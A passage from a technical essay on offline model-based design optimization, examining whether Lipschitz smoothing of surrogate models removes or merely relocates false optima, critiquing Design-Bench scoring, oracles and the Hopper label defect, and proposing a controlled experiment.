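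The one-variable example suggests why a cap and a distance penalty might work well together. The records again run from 0 to 1, and the unsmoothed surrogate has a spike at x = 1.2. Suppose the search subtracts 2 from the prediction for each unit of distance from the data.

| Surrogate | Penalty per unit of distance | Chosen design | Predicted score before penalty | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
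| With spike | 0 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Smoothed, L̂ = 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| With spike | 2 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Smoothed, L̂ = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The penalty alone fails because the spike is so close to the data that the penalty there is only 0.4. To remove the spike, the penalty would have to exceed 16 per unit of distance, which would also rule out almost any real improvement. The cap alone leaves the trend in place, but the penalty and the cap together return the best record.

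Knowing the cap L̂ also lets the engineer work out how large a penalty is sufficient, which would otherwise be uncertain. If the penalty per unit of distance is greater than L̂, it grows faster than the prediction can as the search moves away from the data, so the search returns a recorded design. But a penalty this large prevents the search from finding anything new. If the true score had kept rising to x = 3, the combination of cap and penalty would have missed an improvement of 2. A penalty below L̂ can allow new designs, but the engineer must then judge how far to trust the trend.

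## What the benchmark scores can and cannot show

A Design-Bench score leaves out the surrogate's prediction, so a rise in the score can't show whether smoothing removed the false optima or moved them. Two searches that end at designs with a true score of 0.6 get the same benchmark score, even if one surrogate predicted 0.65 and the other 2.0.

### The best of 128 designs

Trabucco and colleagues score a batch of designs because it is very hard to produce a single excellent one from offline data alone. But taking the best of the batch makes the test much easier. If each proposal independently has a 5 per cent chance of beating the best record, the chance that at least one of 128 does so is 1 − 0.95^128, or about 0.999, even though 95 per cent of proposals fail. An engineer who could build only three of them would succeed about 14 per cent of the time.

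This success rate also levels off in the range where measuring differences would be most useful. Increasing each proposal's chance of success from 1 to 5 per cent raises the rate from 0.72 to 0.999. Increasing that chance further to 50 per cent, as a method might do if it removed about half of the false optima, adds only 0.001.

Comparing methods by their best score also favors those whose scores vary more. If a method's true scores are normally distributed, the best of 128 lies about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. A method with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2 therefore gets about 0.82, while one with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05 gets only about 0.73, even though its typical design is twice as good.

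In practice, the 128 proposals aren't independent, because the same surrogate guides every search. One false trend in the surrogate can make them all fail. A poor best score is therefore strong evidence of false optima, as with plain gradient ascent on the Ant, but a good best score is only weak evidence that they are gone.

*ROMO* (2023), a paper on improving mediocre designs when some of their variables must stay fixed, shows how much the best and median scores can differ. One experiment uses the Hartmann function, which has three variables and a maximum of 3.86. Each method starts from 100 low-scoring designs, and the scores are averages over five runs.

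| Surrogate | Best design | Median design |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 2.59 | 0.88 |
| Invariant (IOM) | 2.80 | 0.57 |
| Conservative (COMs) | 2.68 | 1.03 |
| Retrieval only | 3.59 | 0.52 |
| ROMO (network plus retrieval) | 3.72 | 2.29 |

The retrieval-only surrogate, which looks up similar records before it predicts a score, has the lowest median score, though its best score is nearly the highest. IOM is more relevant to smoothing because *ROMO* describes IOM's learned surfaces as more uniformly flat than the others. IOM's best design is better than the plain network's by an amount within the noise, but its median is worse by about 2.3 standard errors. These results come from only one small function, and the paper's description of flatness is based on plots that may not show small bumps.

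*ROMO* also tests seven methods on a version of the Hopper task. Their medians range only from 205 to 223 and their 90th percentiles from 506 to 533, but their best scores range from 763 to 1,657. The method with the highest median has the second-lowest best score. The ranking by best score therefore depends on a few exceptional designs in each batch.

### Tables, simulators and trained oracles

A score also depends on the oracle that computes it. For the two DNA tasks, Trabucco and colleagues have a measured binding strength for every possible sequence, so the oracle never has to extrapolate. But these tasks provide little evidence about whether smoothing moves false optima elsewhere. The eight-letter dataset contains half of all possible sequences, and each sequence has 24 neighbours that differ from it by one letter. Most designs are therefore probably one letter away from a sequence in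 the dataset, which leaves no region far from the data for a false optimum to move to.

The Ant, D'Kitty and Hopper tasks are better suited to studying relocation, because a simulator can score a design at any distance from the data. But for the Ant and D'Kitty, the simulator scores a body together with its controller. Yu and colleagues describe a controller trained on one fixed body, while Trabucco and colleagues describe one that takes the body's shape as an input. Either controller may perform badly on a very unusual body, so a low score far from the data might be due to the controller. The surrogate's prediction would still be wrong, because the surrogate is meant to predict the combined score, but the same body might run well with a better controller.

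Simulated scores are also noisy. Ant and D'Kitty scores are averages of 16 simulator runs, whereas a Hopper score comes from a single run. If 128 Hopper controllers were equally good and their scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of s, the best score would be about 2.6s too high by chance. Averaging 16 runs would reduce this to about 0.65s.

The oracle for superconductors is a random forest, an average of many decision trees. Each tree divides the designs into boxes and predicts the average training score within each box. The forest therefore cannot predict a score above the highest in its training data, and its prediction stops changing once a design moves beyond the outermost boxes. It also returns a score for any list of 86 numbers, even if the list describes a formula that no chemist could make.

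An oracle like this can hide the fact that an exploitable optimum has moved. Suppose again that the true score is x up to x = 1 and 2 − x after that, and that the oracle is a forest trained on designs from 0 to 1.2. Beyond 1.2, its prediction stays at about 0.8. If a search on a smoothed surrogate ends at x = 3 with a prediction of 3, the true score is −1, so the true gap is 4. Using the forest's prediction instead of the true score gives a gap of about 2.2 and makes the design look almost as good as the best record.

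Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that trained oracles may not always be accurate, but accept this because real experiments would make benchmarking too slow. They train these oracles on more data than the optimiser sees. The superconductor forest's predictions have a rank correlation of 0.921 with measured scores on held-out materials. Those materials come from the same collection as the training data, so the figure doesn't apply to formulas that a search invents.

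*ExPT* (2023) leaves superconductors out of its tests because the recorded scores correlate only weakly with the oracle's predictions for the same materials. This is hard to reconcile with the oracle's held-out correlation of 0.921, since a forest normally predicts its own training data better than held-out data. The weak correlation may come from a fault in the released code or a different version of the oracle.

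In three of the six tasks in Yu and colleagues' main test, the oracle that scores designs is a trained model. It is a random forest for molecules and superconductors. For fluorescent proteins it is a Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to its training data. RoMA's gains on these tasks show that its designs score well on a second fitted model, which is weaker evidence than a good score from a simulator or a lookup table.

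### Smoothness built into the tasks

A fitted oracle may also be smoother than the real function it approximates. Dufour, Heinimann and Fua (2026), in *Generative Refinement for Low-Budget Black Box Optimization*, argue that the superconductor oracle "retains a smoothness bias". They suggest that the smoothness of the Ant, D'Kitty and superconductor tasks helped a Gaussian process outscore their method in searches limited to 100 oracle queries.

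This kind of bias could favour a smoothed surrogate. Suppose the real score drops from 1 to 0 at a single point, and the fitted oracle spreads the drop over half a unit, with a slope of −2. A surrogate with L̂ = 2 can match the oracle exactly, so its benchmark error is zero. Just past the drop, though, it predicts almost 0.5 when the real score is 0. A steeper surrogate that followed the real drop more closely would do worse on the benchmark.

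The evidence that this happens in Design-Bench is weak. Dufour and colleagues raise the issue to explain results in which their method did poorly, but they don't measure the smoothness of any oracle. On superconductors, the Gaussian process beat their method by only 3.03 to 2.98. They also say that evolutionary searches generated the three robot datasets, which could separately bias the benchmark towards evolutionary methods. Yu and colleagues contradict this for Hopper, saying that its data come from 32 controllers saved repeatedly during training. The supposed bias also doesn't reliably help smoothing, since RoMA's median superconductor was worse than plain gradient ascent's in Hoang and colleagues' comparison.

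Synthetic test functions have exact formulas, but Kim and colleagues warn that the functions are often smooth and leave out the sudden changes found in real tasks, such as when changing one amino acid dramatically alters a protein's properties. A smoothed surrogate that does well on such a function may still fail on a protein.

### The defect in the Hopper task

The Hopper task has a more serious problem, which matters here because RoMA's component ablation uses only this task. *Generative Pretraining for Black-Box Optimization* (2022) reports that the recorded scores of the 3,200 controllers range from 87.93 to 1,361.61, but the oracle's scores for the same controllers range only from 56.26 to 786.79. The two sets of scores differ greatly for the ten controllers with the highest recorded scores. Only six controllers have recorded scores in the upper half of the recorded range.

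According to *ROMO*, the mismatch arose because the recorded scores came from applying an oracle meant for normalised network weights to unnormalised ones. This is puzzling, because wrongly scaled weights would usually make a controller hop worse, yet the recorded scores are the higher ones. *ROMO* relabels the data with a corrected oracle and keeps the task. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) calls the mismatch a bug and drops the task, and *ExPT* also drops it.

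The defect probably affects the version that Yu and colleagues used. Their dataset also has 3,200 controllers with 5,126 weights each and a highest score of 1,361.6, so they very likely trained on the same labels. It is less certain that their 2021 oracle disagreed with those labels in the same way, but later scores suggest that it did. On a scale from 0 for the lowest recorded score to 1 for the highest, RoMA's median Hopper score is 0.371 in Yu and colleagues' paper and 0.370 in Hoang and colleagues' later test. The best scores for plain gradient ascent are 0.756 and 0.780. The later test probably used a release with the mismatch. If so, agreement this close would be surprising unless the earlier oracle behaved in much the same way.

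However, *Generative Pretraining for Black-Box Optimization* reports in a footnote that an attempt to reproduce RoMA's results on the latest Design-Bench release failed. This suggests that something had changed between releases, but the footnote doesn't include which tasks were affected.

If the mismatch was present, the ablation is still a fair comparison in one respect, because every version of RoMA had the same labels and oracle, but the reason for the improvement becomes doubtful. A surrogate that fits the records perfectly would overestimate the score of the highest-labeled controller by at least 575. Smoothing makes it harder to fit a few isolated high scores, which on this task are among the least accurate labels. RoMA's components may therefore have helped partly by reducing the influence of bad labels, a benefit that would not carry over to a task with correct ones.

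The mismatch also changes comparisons with the best recorded controller. Its recorded score is 1,361.6, but the oracle would give it at most 787. Plain gradient ascent's best score of 1,051 is below the recorded score but would beat the oracle's. RoMA's median of 560 would still be below both. Repeating the ablation on *ROMO*'s relabelled data would show how much of RoMA's gain depends on the faulty labels.

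*Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* also drops the drug-molecule task, because almost all methods score the same on it, and the neural architecture task, because evaluating it takes too much computation. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* keeps the same five Design-Bench tasks: Ant, D'Kitty, superconductors and the two DNA tasks. Of these, only Ant and D'Kitty have both an oracle that never extrapolates from data and enough room for a search to move far from the designs in the dataset.

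### Missing measurements

Papers on smoothing usually omit the measurements that would show whether it removes exploitable optima or moves them elsewhere. Yu and colleagues do not report the distances from their final designs to the data, the gaps between predicted and true scores, or a measured Lipschitz constant for their surrogate. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization* trains with a Lipschitz loss but evaluates the result mainly by final scores. Its improved models beat the basic ones in 14 of 18 comparisons, though many of the differences are small relative to the variation between runs. The improved models also add a second loss, which separates the data from different tasks, so these scores alone can't isolate the effect of smoothness.

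Two of the missing quantities are easy to report. Computing the distance from the final design to the data requires only the design and the dataset. The gap between the surrogate's prediction and the oracle's score takes one subtraction, because the experimenter already has both numbers. Yao and colleagues, for example, reported their surrogate's error on the molecules that a search found.

The Lipschitz constant takes more work to measure, but an experimenter can bound it from above by the product of the layer norms and from below by the largest gradient norm found at any record or along any search path. If the lower bound is 0.8 and the upper bound is 1.0, the experimenter knows fairly precisely how smooth the surrogate is, but an upper bound of 40 would be too loose to be informative.

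Physical tests are also missing. Yu and colleagues note that they evaluated RoMA's designs only with simulators and trained models, and that real-world tasks may bring unexpected difficulties. A laboratory that can make only a few designs would normally choose those with the highest predictions, which are also the most likely to be overestimates. Testing them would measure the difference between predicted and actual performance where it matters most, without the advantage of taking the best of 128 designs.

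### An experiment that could settle the question

A controlled experiment with existing tools could test whether Lipschitz smoothing removes exploitable optima or moves them elsewhere. The experimenter would train one network architecture on the Ant data with Lipschitz caps of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and also without a cap. Ten training runs at each setting would show how much the results vary by chance. Every search would start from the same 128 records and stay within the same limits on each design variable.

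The optimiser should take steps of fixed length 0.05, so that a lower cap doesn't slow the search. No rule should stop the search or shrink its steps as the predicted score rises. The experimenter would examine each search after 50, 150, 500 and 1,500 steps, when it could have travelled up to 2.5, 7.5, 25 and 75 units. The longer runs have ample time to reach the limits of the design space.

At each of these points, the experimenter would record the prediction, the true score, the distance to the nearest record and the length of the gradient. For each surrogate, the experimenter would also record the upper and lower Lipschitz bounds and the error on held-out records. With six settings, ten training runs, 128 searches and four checkpoints, the simulator would have to score 30,720 designs. At 16 runs per design and 100 time steps per run, this would take about 49 million time steps, less than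 a sixth of the 320 million that Yu and colleagues describe for training the Hopper controllers.

The two answers predict different results.

| Measurement | Smoothing removes false optima | Smoothing moves them |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap after 1,500 steps | falls to about the held-out error as the cap is lowered | stays well above the held-out error |
| Median true score during the search | settles near its highest value | falls after an early peak |
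| Distance to the data | may be small or large | grows until the search reaches a limit or a false peak |

Short runs could look the same whether smoothing removes exploitable optima or moves them, because lowering the Lipschitz cap removes spikes near the data in either case, but long runs should differ. If the remaining error comes from a false trend with a slope of 0.3, caps of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 all leave that trend intact, and the median gap after 1,500 steps should hardly change between them. A cap of 0.25 would restrict the trend, but it might also stop the surrogate from fitting the records, which would shrink the gap without improving the designs. A higher held-out error and an unchanged true score would indicate this.

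Smoothing may well lead some of the 128 searches to sound designs and others to distant false optima, so the experimenter should report how many searches end each way, as well as the medians. It would also help to score random designs at the same distances from the data as the final ones. If the surrogate overestimates the final designs much more than the random ones, the search is still exploiting the surrogate's errors. If it overestimates both by similar amounts, the surrogate is unreliable at that distance in general.

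Repeating the experiment on a formula with an adjustable drop would test whether the answer depends on the smoothness of the task. The experimenter could make the true score fall with a slope of 1, 10 or 100 just beyond the records and change nothing else. The records, surrogates and search paths would be identical in all three versions, so any difference in the gap would come from the true objective. Placing the drop inside the region the records cover would instead test whether a capped surrogate can still steer the search away from a drop it is too smooth to fit.
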